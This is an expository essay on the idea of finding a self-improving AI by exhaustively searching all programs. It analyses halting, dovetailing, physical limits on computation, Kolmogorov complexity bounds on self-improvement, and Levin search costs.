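# Searching all programs for a self-improving one: the size of the search and the problem of recognising success

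## The proposal to search all programs

Exhaustive program search is a thought experiment about obtaining a superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) without first understanding intelligence. Every computer program is a finite sequence of 0s and 1s, and a simple procedure can list all such sequences. If a program exists that would keep making itself more intelligent, it is in the list. The proposal is to start at the top, run each sequence as a program, and wait for the self-improving one.

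Most of this is correct. The list is complete, a computer can generate it, and a search that runs long enough will eventually start the right program, if one exists. But the proposal leaves out how much computation it would take to get that far, and it includes no way to recognise the right program once it is running. Computer scientists have learned a good deal about both problems, often while studying something else.

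### Strings, machines and programs that never stop

A bit is a single 0 or 1, and a bit string is a finite sequence of bits. Programmers usually write programs as text, but a computer stores each character as a pattern of bits, usually eight, so a program of 100 characters is also a string of 800 bits. A trained neural network's billions of numbers are also stored as bits, along with the code that uses them. A search through all bit strings therefore includes every kind of software.

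A universal machine can run any program supplied to it as a bit string. An ordinary laptop would qualify if its memory had no limit. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes such a machine as a function U from bit strings to bit strings, where U(p) = x means that the machine outputs x when it runs the program p. Some programs never stop running, and for these there is no x. Which string encodes which program depends on the machine, so a string that sorts names on one may be gibberish on another. A string picked at random will usually be gibberish on any machine, and tends to stop at once or loop.

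The list of strings starts with the shortest and puts those of equal length in numerical order: the empty string, then 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. A string's position in the list is the binary number formed by writing a 1 in front of it. For example, 11 becomes 111, which is seven, and 11 is the seventh string. Every string therefore has a finite position, and a computer that counts upwards from one will eventually reach every string.

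Listing all programs is so easy that the proposal should arouse some suspicion. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, remarks that a library of all possible books contains no information. He is discussing a future society that produces too much information, but the remark applies equally to a list of all programs. The instruction "print every string" is only a line or two long, so any value in the search must come from picking out one string.

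If the searcher runs the programs one after another, it will never get past the first one that loops forever. It would help to know in advance which programs to skip. Deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input is called the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. *Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay that touches on self-improving minds, lists solving the halting problem among the things that a closed computable system provably cannot do.

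Many programs are easy to classify as halting or not. For example, a program that consists of the instruction "stop" will halt. But suppose a program goes through the even numbers from four upwards and halts at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false. A general method for predicting halting would have to settle that conjecture and every other question of the same form.

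If a program halts, running it for long enough will confirm this, but no amount of running can confirm that a program never halts, since it might still stop at the next step. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question decidable when some program answers it correctly for every input in finite time. Halting is only semi-decidable, which means that a program can confirm every yes but may run forever when the answer is no.

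Dovetailing prevents the search from stalling by running all the programs in turns, a few steps at a time, so that none can block the others. However, it does not show which unfinished programs are worth continuing to run, and the program the searcher wants, one that keeps improving, is presumably among the unfinished ones.

### What the search is looking for

The search is for a seed program, one that would start a process of repeated self-improvement. It need not be clever at first. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, traces the idea to a 1950 passage in which Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. Turing hoped that a child's brain contained so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program, and assumed that educating the program would take about as much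 work as educating a human child. A seed of this kind would be short, so an exhaustive search would reach it early in the list, but it would have to run for a long time before it showed any results.

Some software only modifies itself, like a computer virus that rewrites its own code to escape detection. Other software tunes itself to its task without changing its basic method. Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that "gets better at getting better", so that each improvement also makes it more able to improve further. Designing a faster kind of memory might qualify, but buying more memory does not. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example.

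A program that optimises other programs for speed can be applied to its own code, but it narrowly misses the definition because its gains soon run out. In Yampolskiy's illustration, the first pass might make the program 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gain is zero. If the gains kept shrinking in the same proportion, all the passes after the second would together add less than one percentage point.

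An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level through recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for it in the mid-1960s. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design better machines than any human can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

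Much depends on how large each step is. The philosopher David Chalmers recast the argument as an induction, in which each system builds a slightly more capable successor until, after enough generations, one is superintelligent. As Yampolskiy points out, this assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. The optimising program is a small case in which this does not happen. Whether the thesis holds for intelligence in general is an empirical question that Good does not answer in his argument.

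An intelligence explosion does not have to go on forever. Hutter defines it as rapidly increasing intelligence far beyond the human level, and uses "intelligence singularity" for infinite intelligence in finite time. The explosion that Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) consider leads to "vastly superhuman" AI, which could still have an upper limit. Searching for a program that improves without limit therefore sets a much stricter requirement than searching for one that becomes far more intelligent than people.

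It may even require something impossible, depending on how one measures intelligence. In tic-tac-toe nobody can play better than a perfect strategy, and perfect strategies are easy to find. Chess also has a perfect strategy, though no computer could find it by brute force in practice. Hutter describes a general measure of intelligence that gives every agent a number between zero and one, according to how well it would perform on average over all the environments it might face. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run, has the highest number, so intelligence has a ceiling on this scale. Hutter then observes that replacing the intelligence I with 1/(1 − I) removes the ceiling. The score of a chess program that approaches perfect play then tends to infinity, although the program's moves are the same as before.

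The phrase "keeps making itself more intelligent" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a score, a computable number that rates the program's performance at each step of its run. Self-improvement is then unbounded if the score eventually passes every finite level. No program can achieve this if the score cannot exceed one, so the search would have nothing to find. A score with no upper limit may still grow for uninteresting reasons. For example, a program that gives the same answers faster would raise any score that rewards speed, and Hutter finds it hard to distinguish clearly between being faster and being more intelligent.

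### Where the proposal appears

People who discuss the exhaustive search seldom suggest carrying it out. Yampolskiy mentions it when classifying the two fundamental ways a system might discover improvements to itself. One is brute force, which goes through all possible strings of source code up to some size limit and selects one that provably brings an improvement. The other assumes that the system already has some scientific competence and uses it to engineer and test its own replacement. For Yampolskiy, the fundamental open problem of the field was whether any system can deliberately invent a more capable one. Most of the appeal of brute force is that it avoids this problem, since the searcher does not have to be competent at anything.

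According to Yampolskiy, brute-force search is certain to find a superior program if one exists, but it is not computationally feasible. That certainty is weaker if the search accepts only provable improvements. Such a search will find a better program if the program fits within the size limit and a proof of its superiority exists, but it will miss a better program that has no such proof. Nobody knows the minimum size of a seed program, and Yampolskiy allows that brute force might succeed if this "minimal genome" turned out to be very small.

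The theory built around AIXI contains the most exact version of the idea. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a procedure that runs every program within a given length and computation time and picks the best output. The paper compares this to monkeys typing until one of them writes Shakespeare. The procedure fixes both limits beforehand and chooses an output in every cycle, whereas the thought experiment of searching all programs waits for one program to start improving itself.

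Researchers who work on the theory do not treat it as a plan for building an AI. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) calls AIXI the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour, and closes by asking, among other questions, whether anyone can construct super-intelligent agents at all. Catt criticises trial and error more bluntly, pointing out that nobody reached the moon by building lots of different rockets in the hope that one might work. Catt still sees a use for AIXI, comparing it to the exhaustive analysis of chess, which no machine can complete but which prepared the way for practical chess programs.

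The search came up on the discussion forum LessWrong, in an argument about whether algorithms could ever produce an intelligence explosion. *AI is not enough*, the post that began the argument, holds that they could not, because some algorithm would have to choose the seed program, another would have to choose that algorithm, and so on without end. It concludes that something other than an algorithm must make the first choice. The regress is not convincing, because a person can write the first algorithm by hand, and an algorithm that goes through all possible programs is short enough for anyone to write. The post's author answered, correctly, that going through all programs does not select any of them.

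Searching all programs can work when wrong answers can be detected. To find the prime factors of a large number, for example, one can run all programs in turns and stop when one prints a list of primes whose product is that number. This is extremely wasteful, but it works because checking that the listed numbers are prime and multiplying them together exposes every wrong answer. There is no such check for a seed program. Another participant objected that producing and testing every string of up to 1,000 bits would take a huge amount of computation, and that 1,000 bits might still be too few for an intelligent program. The participant was guessing about the length and did not estimate how long such a program would have to be.

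*Computation complexity of AGI design*, another LessWrong post, assumes a measure that rates programs by their intelligence and treats designing an AI as a search for a program with a high rating. It conjectures that the difficulty of this search grows exponentially with the length of the program. Evolution, however, found human intelligence with limited resources. The post's reply is that evolution was extraordinarily lucky, and that in an infinite universe observers exist only in the places where that luck held. A less drastic answer is that evolution built on whatever already worked instead of going through genomes in order of length, so its success shows little about how hard the search is for a method that cannot build on earlier results.

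### Three separate questions

Objections to the amount of computation required tend to conflate the number of programs in the list with the time each one needs. Even a short list could be hopeless to search if each program had to run for long enough. If the seed program were only 30 bits long, a computer could list every candidate up to that length within minutes, but the seed might still learn slowly. Yampolskiy notes that a human infant needs decades of education to reach adult performance. A search that allowed each program one hour would reject a program that learned as slowly as an infant, along with the gibberish.

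Recognising success is a separate problem from the size of the search, and a faster computer does not help with it. Even if a machine were so fast that neither the length of the list nor the length of the runs mattered, the searcher would still have to say which of an enormous number of running programs will go on improving. Hutter argues that an advanced society of programs would have good reason to compress its information, and that information compressed as far as possible is indistinguishable from random noise. Even on close inspection from the outside, the one run worth finding could therefore look much like the countless worthless ones.

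## How many programs would have to be tried

Each bit is 0 or 1, so there are 2^n strings of exactly n bits. The number of strings of every length up to n, including the empty string, is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^n. Doubling this sum removes the 1 at the start and adds 2^(n+1) at the end, which increases it by 2^(n+1) − 1. Doubling a number increases it by its own value, so the sum is 2^(n+1) − 1. For n = 3 this gives 15, which is the position of 111 in the list. Each extra bit of maximum length roughly doubles the list, and more than half of the strings in it have the maximum length.

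Suppose that a computer could test each string with a single operation. No real computer could do this, but the assumption favours the search. Suppose also that the computer performs 10^18 operations a second, about as many as a very large supercomputer, and has been running since the Big Bang. Edge's *The Computational Universe*, in which the physicist Seth Lloyd explains a similar calculation, gives the age of the universe as about 13 billion years and the length of a year as π × 10^7 seconds. The computer would have run for about 4 × 10^17 seconds and performed about 4 × 10^35 operations, slightly more than 2^118. That is enough to test every string of up to 117 bits and some 118-bit strings. In ordinary text, 118 bits is less than 15 characters.

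More computers would help very little. Doubling the computing power lets the search cover programs one bit longer, and a million times as much power adds only 20 bits.

### A physical limit

*Computational capacity of the universe* (Lloyd, 2001) calculates how much computation all the matter in the universe could have performed so far. Lloyd started from a quantum mechanical theorem that gives the shortest time in which a physical system can change from one state to a completely distinct one. This time is shorter for systems with more energy, and a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Dividing the energy among many processors working in parallel does not raise the total, because each then runs more slowly.

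Lloyd calculated the energy by multiplying the density of matter ρ by c², where c is the speed of light, and by the volume of the observable universe, roughly (ct)³ at age t. Dividing the energy by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying that by the age gives a total of about ρc⁵t⁴/ħ. With measured values for the density and the age, the total is about 10^120 operations.

Since 10^120 is about 2^398.6, the universe working as a single computer could have covered programs of about 398 bits, or just under 50 characters of text. Lloyd ignored numerical factors such as 2 and π, but a tenfold error would shift the limit by only about three bits. The number of operations grows with the square of the universe's age, so a universe twice as old would have covered two more bits. Lloyd also estimated that all the computers ever made had performed at most about 2 × 10^31 operations by 2001,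 enough for about 104 bits, which is fewer than 300 bits below the limit for the whole universe.

The search could run out of memory before it runs out of time. Lloyd estimated that the matter in the universe can store about 10^90 bits, so a search that kept even one bit for every unfinished program would exceed that capacity before it had started all the 300-bit strings. It could avoid this by discarding unfinished runs and restarting them later with a longer time limit.

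Omohundro (2014), in *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits*, makes the same comparison with a larger estimate of 10^122 operations. The hundredfold increase adds fewer than seven bits. Omohundro concludes that even a superintelligence using the whole universe could not find a random 500-bit cryptographic key by brute force. This is right for a search that tries the keys one at a time. But Omohundro describes the universe as a massive quantum computer, and a quantum computer can search a list in roughly the square root of the list's length in steps. For 500 bits it would need about 2^250 steps, far fewer than 10^120. Quantum search would roughly double the limit, to just under 800 bits.

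### Many strings contain the same program

Comparing these limits with the length of real software exaggerates the difficulty of the search, because much of a typical program could be different without affecting what it does. Real software often runs to millions of bits, but the search would need fewer than 2 to the power of that many trials. Suppose a program of 8,000 bits contains 3,000 bits of comments, which the machine ignores. Any other comments would do as well, so at least 2^3000 strings of this length do the same thing. At least one string in 2^5000 therefore works, rather than the one in 2^8000 expected from counting every bit.

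*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-delimiting program as one that also encodes its own length, so that the machine can detect where to stop reading. If the shortest self-delimiting program that works has k bits, every longer string that begins with it works too. A searcher who tosses a coin for each bit will spell out that program in the first k tosses with probability 2^-k, however many tosses follow, so the expected number of trials is 2^k. Trying strings in order of length takes about as many trials, since the search reaches every string of k bits within 2^(k+1) − 1 trials.

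The estimate of 2^k may be somewhat too high, because other working programs also improve the odds. A few longer ones make little difference, since each extra bit halves the chance of finding a program. But if a million unrelated programs of k bits all worked, the expected number of trials would fall by a factor of about a million, as if the program were 20 bits shorter. Nobody knows how common working seed programs are.

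The length k also depends on the programming language. Legg (2006) explains in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that changing from one universal machine to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, because a program of fixed length can make either machine simulate the other. Mathematicians can usually ignore this constant because it does not grow with the objects they study, but it matters in a search because it appears in the exponent of the number of trials. If the simulation program takes 1,000 bits, changing machines could multiply the number of trials by 2^1000.

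One could even design a language in which the single bit 1 stands for a complete seed program. The search would then succeed at the third string in the list, but the designer would already have to know the seed. A language with useful built-in instructions also shortens the search by supplying part of the answer, though a smaller part.

### How short a seed could be

Yampolskiy remarked that brute force might succeed if the smallest possible seed is very small. Here "very small" means up to about 118 bits for the imaginary supercomputer and about 398 bits for the universe. No theory gives the minimum length of a seed program, so the available estimates come from comparisons with things that are already intelligent.

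*Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008), a mailing-list message about recursive self-improvement (RSI), estimates the genetic information behind the human brain at about 10^7 bits and the knowledge a brain can learn at about 10^9 bits. A search for a seed as large as that genetic information would take 2^10,000,000 trials. That number has about three million digits, while Lloyd's total for the universe has 121.

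The comparison is rough. The human genome contains about three billion letters, or six billion bits. Mahoney's figure for the brain is less than 1% of that, and nobody knows exactly which parts of the genome should count towards it. Genome length is also a poor guide to what an organism can do, since a Japanese flowering plant has a genome about 50 times as long as ours. Many changes to the human genome have no noticeable effect, and evolution did not select for the shortest design, so a much shorter program might produce a brain just as good. But a genome does nothing without a cell to read it. The cell acts as part of the programming language, and a program that also had to describe the cell would be longer.

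Another approach is to ask whether intelligence follows from a few general principles or depends on a large collection of special tricks. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, compare such a collection to a telephone directory, in which no simple edit of the first half will produce the thousands of numbers in the second. If intelligence were like that, every program for it would be long. Their evidence weakly favours general principles. Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, which suggests that adding more of the same structure helps. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates.

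A theory can be simple by the standards of science and still be far too long to find by exhaustive search. A single page of text has perhaps 2,500 characters, or 20,000 bits, and good compression would still leave thousands of bits. Even if the principles of intelligence fit on one page, searching every string up to that length would be impossible.

Very short programs can be intelligent if running time does not matter. Salamon and colleagues point out that some learning algorithms, given unlimited data and infinite computing power, will predict any source of data at least as well as any other computable predictor. These algorithms fit easily in 100 lines of Python. AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, is also short but extremely slow. Salamon and colleagues leave open whether any equally general algorithm can run on realistic hardware, and whether it would also be short.

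A hundred lines of Python take up roughly 24,000 bits, but other languages are more compact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, bets in *Complexity and Intelligence* that some Turing machine with about 15 states would produce a civilisation too large to express in ordinary notation. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. With 15 states and two symbols, the table has 30 rules. Each rule specifies one of two symbols to write, one of two directions to move and one of 16 states to enter next, including the halting state, so there are 64 possibilities per rule. That makes 64^30 machines, or 2^180.

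If Yudkowsky's bet is right, a list of only 2^180 programs includes one that would simulate a vast civilisation. The imaginary supercomputer could not try them all, but the universe could, at one operation per program. The bet is a guess, and nobody has identified such a program. It would also have to run for an extremely long time to simulate the evolution of its civilisation from nothing.

### Hall's threshold

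A program can be intelligent without being able to improve itself indefinitely. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asks whether there is a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit, and calls this hypothetical level "universality". Human intelligence might not be enough. If people can eventually build an artificial mind equal to their own, that mind could presumably build another equal to itself, but it does not follow that either of them could build anything better.

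Hall considers several reasons to doubt that any program could pass the threshold. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never create an artificial chimpanzee. AM and Eurisko, two early programs that discovered new concepts, at first appeared to work well but then stopped making progress. Hall also reports the argument that a system must be biased towards some kinds of explanation to learn quickly, and that the stronger this bias is, the fewer things the system can learn.

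Hall finds science the most persuasive argument on the other side. An individual has a limited memory and lifespan and may become set in mistaken ways, while a community of researchers can replace its members and abandon its assumptions. Hall sees no upper bound on what such a community can learn. He suggests that the average person may fall just short of universality and that the scientific community exceeds it. If so, an AI takeoff would require a community of programs at the level of research scientists.

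This is suggestive, but we would also expect a few centuries of progress if science had a limit that it has not yet reached. In *The Future of AI* (2025), Matt Mahoney, whose genome figures appear above, argues that intelligence has no single threshold for a machine to cross, since computers have long been smarter than people on some tests and not on others.

Hall's threshold is a level of capability, not a length in bits, but it affects k because it determines which programs count as successes. The shortest program that improves without limit cannot be shorter than the shortest one that learns, and it may be much longer. Going from an individual to a community would probably add very little length, though, because an instruction to run a million copies of a program and pass messages between them is short. Most of the added computation would go into running the copies.

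### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, since usually no program can do better than copy it out. Finzi and colleagues put the chance that a random string can be produced by a program at least c bits shorter than itself below 2^-c, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by ten bits. The k in the estimate of 2^k trials is a similar quantity, except that the program has to improve itself instead of printing a particular string.

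In this sense of complexity, a part can be more complex than the whole. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky supposes that a 500-bit program encoding the laws of physics could simulate the whole universe. The universe would then have a complexity of 500 bits. The Earth alone would have a far higher complexity, because a program that printed only the Earth would also have to specify where in the universe to find it.

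A program that receives no input and uses no random numbers cannot raise its complexity by much, because the program plus the instruction "run this" describes whatever it prints. Finzi and colleagues state the general rule as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, which means that applying a procedure f to an object x adds at most the complexity of f and a fixed constant. Mahoney's 2008 message lists a version of this rule among arguments against recursive self-improvement.

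### Mahoney's model of a self-improving program

Mahoney later turned the idea into a formal model. As Yampolskiy describes it, a goal is a function G that assigns a number to every possible output. P(t) is what the program P prints when given t as input and t steps to run, or 0 if it has not halted by then. P has the goal G if, beyond some point, extra time never makes its output worse and always eventually makes it better. Reddy (2020), in *Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the example of a program that has t steps to find a large prime number.

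Roughly, another program Q improves on P if both have the same goal, Q eventually scores higher than P, and Q never falls behind again. An improving sequence is an infinite series of programs P₁, P₂, P₃, … in which each improves on the one before. Mahoney reserves the input −1 for making a program print its successor. P₁ is a recursively self-improving program if it prints P₂ on this input, P₂ prints P₃, and so on through an improving sequence.

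Some trivial programs meet this definition. Suppose the goal is to print a large number, and P₁ prints t + 1. On the input −1, it prints a copy of its own code with the 1 changed to a 2. Its successor prints t + 2, the next one prints t + 3, and the scores rise forever. None of these programs is better than the first at designing successors.

Mahoney described his example program as "rather trivial" when he announced it on the mailing list. Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, objected that there is no real difference between a program that rewrites itself and one that merely changes its data. Mahoney agreed, and accepted that under his definitions a self-improving program is no different from any program whose output gets better with more time. He proposed to separate the two by requiring that self-improvement use only information available at the start. This excludes human education, evolution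 and machine learning.

The complexity of the nth version is easy to bound. To produce Pₙ, it is enough to have the seed P₁, the number n and a short instruction to run each version on the input −1 until n versions exist. The instruction has a fixed length. Legg gives a way of writing n in at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1 bits that also marks where the number ends. Therefore

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c,

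where c is a constant that does not depend on n. The millionth version can exceed the complexity of the seed by about 30 bits plus the constant, and the billionth by about 41. Yampolskiy summarises Mahoney's result as a complexity of order log n, but this describes only the gain, since the seed's own complexity has to be added to it. He takes the result to imply that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

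### Whether the bound rules out self-improvement

The argument sounds conclusive if one equates intelligence with complexity, as does a Twitter user quoted in the LessWrong post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*. The user defined intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world, and argued that predicting more of the world means expressing more of its complexity, so a more intelligent program must be more complex. The user concluded that a program cannot write a more intelligent one, because it cannot write one of higher complexity.

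The mistake is the claim that better predictors must be more complex. The post compares an ideal reasoner, which a short program can specify, with one that makes errors. The second reasoner can be far more complex and still predict worse, because an exact description of it must include all its errors. A commenter on the post compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measurements and draws straight lines between them. The other, which is simpler and more accurate, calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity.

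Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity and Intelligence* that a program can increase its complexity by taking in many random bits, but that this will not help it solve a single mathematical problem. He also imagines a program that simulates a tournament among 10^44 organisms and prints the winner. Because the program produces the winner, the winner's complexity can exceed the program's by at most a small constant. Yet the winner may be able to do things that no organism in the first round could.

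Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, and much of what people call self-improvement is a reduction in running time. The program AlphaZero learned chess and other games by playing against itself. The version before its first game and the version after a billion games have almost the same complexity, because the second can be described as the first plus an instruction to play a billion games, assuming a fixed formula supplies any random choices. But the experienced version can play well immediately, while anyone who had only the description would have to wait for the billion games to finish.

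Finzi and colleagues formalise this reply by measuring information relative to an observer with limited computing power. They begin with pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random string into a long one that no fast algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. The long string has low Kolmogorov complexity, but for an observer limited to fast algorithms it contains almost as much unpredictable information as a truly random string of the same length. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers generally accept but nobody has proved.

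Unpredictable bits don't help a program become more intelligent, so Finzi and colleagues also looked for learnable structure. They used cellular automata, in which a row of cells changes step by step according to a fixed rule, and trained language models to predict the state of a row after 48 steps. They tested three equally short rules. The models quickly mastered one, which produces repeating patterns, and made no progress with another, whose results look random. With the third, they kept improving slowly as training went on, which indicates that running the rule had created patterns worth learning. The experiment shows that a short program can produce structure that is not apparent from its code, but not that a program can improve itself indefinitely.

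Legg's result is the best support for the argument from complexity. For any predictor, one can write a program that runs the predictor and always prints the opposite of what it predicts. The program is only slightly longer than the predictor, and the predictor gets every bit of the program's output wrong. So a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n or more. A sealed seed of 400 bits could not, within any realistic number of versions, become a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits. Giving it more time would not help, because the result holds even with unlimited time and data.

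This does limit closed systems, but it concerns success on every sequence up to a given complexity, including those designed to defeat the predictor. Legg also shows that simple predictors can learn some extremely complex sequences. A program that always predicts 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that is all zeros after some point, however complex its beginning. A program could become much better at science or engineering without being able to predict every sequence of a given complexity.

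The bound also applies only while the program remains sealed. A system that reads books or runs experiments takes in outside information, which can increase its complexity. A sealed program could still make progress in mathematics, where the answers follow from the axioms, but it could not determine how a coin landed in another room. It might simulate many possible worlds, including one like ours, but it would have no way to tell which one it was in.

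The logarithmic bound partly helps the exhaustive search. If a sealed seed of k bits eventually wrote a superintelligent program, that program would also have a complexity of little more than k bits, however long its code. The search could therefore obtain the finished program without trying strings longer than the seed, by running the seed until the program appeared.

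## How long each program would have to run

The limits of 118 and 398 bits assume that a program can be tested in a single operation. Real programs take many steps to produce anything, and a seed that has to learn like a child could take an enormous number. The searcher does not know how many steps the right program needs.

### Taking turns

A search that runs the programs one after another gets stuck at the first one that never stops. Such a program can be as short as a single instruction that jumps to itself. A time limit for each program would let the search continue, but whatever limit the searcher chooses, the right program may need more time.

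Dovetailing needs no fixed limit. In each round, the search starts one new program and runs every unfinished program for one more step. Suppose that programs 1 and 3 never stop, program 2 stops after two steps with a wrong answer, and program 4 prints the right answer at its second step. The search then goes as follows:

| Round | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
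| 1 | step 1 | | | |
| 2 | step 2 | step 1 | | |
| 3 | step 3 | step 2: wrong answer | step 1 | |
| 4 | step 4 | finished | step 2 | step 1 |
| 5 | step 5 | finished | step 3 | step 2: right answer |

The search succeeds in round 5, after 12 steps in total, without having to determine whether programs 1 and 3 would have stopped. In general, the program in position k of the list runs its t-th step in round k + t − 1, so every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs.

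This schedule is reliable but slow. Round r contains up to r steps, so the first r rounds contain up to r(r + 1)/2, and the number of steps needed to reach a program grows with the square of its position. The 40-bit strings start at position 2^40, about 1.1 trillion. If none of the earlier programs stopped, reaching the first 40-bit program would take about 6 × 10^23 steps, or a week for the imaginary supercomputer that performs 10^18 steps a second. The computer would spend nearly all of that week running earlier programs for up to a trillion steps each, even if the right one needed only a million.

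### Levin search

If two methods might solve a problem and nobody knows which is faster, one can run both at half speed and stop when either finishes. Hutter (2007) points out in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that this takes at most twice as long as the faster method alone. Running every program this way requires unequal shares of the time, because an equal share among infinitely many programs would be zero.

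In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a way of choosing the shares. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, he recalls that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov thought the idea of an optimal search too abstract and was more interested in another result. Levin included the search in his paper on that result, which he submitted in a hurry in 1972 because he was in trouble with the Soviet authorities.

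Levin search gives a program of l bits a fraction 2^-l of the computing time. The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that none is the beginning of another, so that these shares add up to no more than the whole. A program's share equals the probability that a series of coin tosses begins with its bits. No series can begin with two of these programs, so the probabilities add up to at most one. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 1110 would receive 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 of the time.

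The cost of the search follows directly. After T steps in total, a program of l bits has received T/2^l of them. If it needs t steps, including the time to check its answer, it finishes when T/2^l = t. Therefore

T = 2^l × t.

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes a version that runs the programs one at a time, in phases. The first phase has a budget of two steps, and the budget doubles each phase. In the phase with 16 steps, a one-bit program gets eight, a two-bit program four, a three-bit program two and a four-bit program one. The search then discards the unfinished runs and starts again with a budget of 32. This avoids storing a huge number of half-finished computations, and the repetition adds little work because the budgets up to T add up to 2 + 4 + 8 + … + T, which is less than 2T.

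Chedid concludes that the search takes less than 2^(l+1) × t steps. This assumes that the right program uses exactly its last allotment. If it only just failed to finish in the previous phase, its last allotment is almost twice as long as it needs, and the bound rises to 2^(l+2) × t. The phases therefore lengthen the search by at most as much as two extra bits of program length would. If the programs were ordinary strings, the search would take longer, because the programs of each length would together use a full budget. According to the formula for this case in Hernández-Orallo's *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), finding a 40-bit program that needs a million steps could take about 59 times as long.

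Ignoring these small factors, a search running at 10^18 steps a second would take about one second to find a 40-bit program that needs a million steps. It would take 13 days at 60 bits, 38,000 years at 80 bits and 40 billion years at 100 bits, about three times the age of the universe. A million steps is also very little, since an ordinary laptop runs that many in about a thousandth of a second.

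Doubling a program's running time lengthens the search as much as adding one bit to the program. A 40-bit program that runs for 2^60 steps therefore takes as long to find as an 80-bit program that runs for 2^20 steps, or about a million. Levin's measure combines the two by adding the program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, and his search finds solutions roughly in order of this sum. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, the measure is computable, because any program that exceeds its time limit can be ruled out.

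Suppose a seed like Turing's child machine had only 30 bits but had to run for three years on the supercomputer before it showed any results. Levin search would need about three billion years to find it. The supercomputer performs about 2^86 steps in three years, so if every seed had to run that long, Lloyd's limit for the whole universe would fall from 398 bits to about 312.

### In what sense the search is optimal

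If a program of length l solves a class of problems with checkable answers, such as factoring whole numbers, Levin search takes at most about 2^l times as long as that program on every problem in the class. This factor does not grow with the size of the problem. So if there is an undiscovered factoring method whose running time grows only slowly with the number of digits, the running time of Levin search grows just as slowly, even though nobody knows the method.

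This guarantee is remarkable, but if the method takes 1,000 bits to write down, the fixed factor is 2^1000. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Jürgen Schmidhuber quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite". He adds that the last runner to finish an Olympic 100-metre race is also only a constant factor slower than the winner, so a constant factor can still matter.

The constant factor ignored in this kind of optimality can be enormous, as an even simpler schedule shows. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) discusses a search that runs the first program at every second step, the second program at every second remaining step, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. The program in position k gets one step in every 2^k, so a program a million places down the list gets one step in 2^1,000,000. The schedule is still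 optimal in the same sense as Levin search, because Levin search is itself a program on the list and the schedule runs it slower by only a constant factor.

Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous. He argues that people must have some efficient and fairly universal method of guessing, because their brains evolved for jumping about in trees and yet they prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He admits that this is just a feeling. Modern mathematicians also start from centuries of earlier results, which leave them much less to search for. Levin asks formally whether one can always speed up an algorithm for the most general search problems tenfold on some infinite set of cases, or whether some algorithm is too good for that. The question was still open when he gave the talk behind his article in 2021.

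Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, gives a partial answer for searches that, like Levin search, learn about a candidate only through its score. The paper proves that in the worst case the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of parts of a program that must change together before the score moves. In one example, a program has 40 unknown settings with two possible values each, and every combination except the right one scores zero. A search by score then needs about 550 billion trials on average. In a related example, where the score rewards each correct setting separately, 21 trials are enough on average. If the score rewards the settings in blocks of ten, about 2,000 trials are enough.

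Under further conditions, Silva derives a trade-off in which each bit of knowledge about a problem's structure at most halves the number of trials that remain. The bound applies only to searches that use only the score. In the first example, anyone who examines the target output can calculate each of the 40 settings with a few arithmetic operations. The bound is also a worst-case result, so it does not prove that a seed program must be this hard to find. But if the score stays flat until the whole program is right, a search by score can do little better than trying every program.

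### The need for a fast check

An arbitrary program can output anything, so Levin search has to check every answer. Checking time counts towards each program's share. If a program needs a million steps to produce its answer and the check takes a billion, the search takes about a thousand times as long as it would with an instant check.

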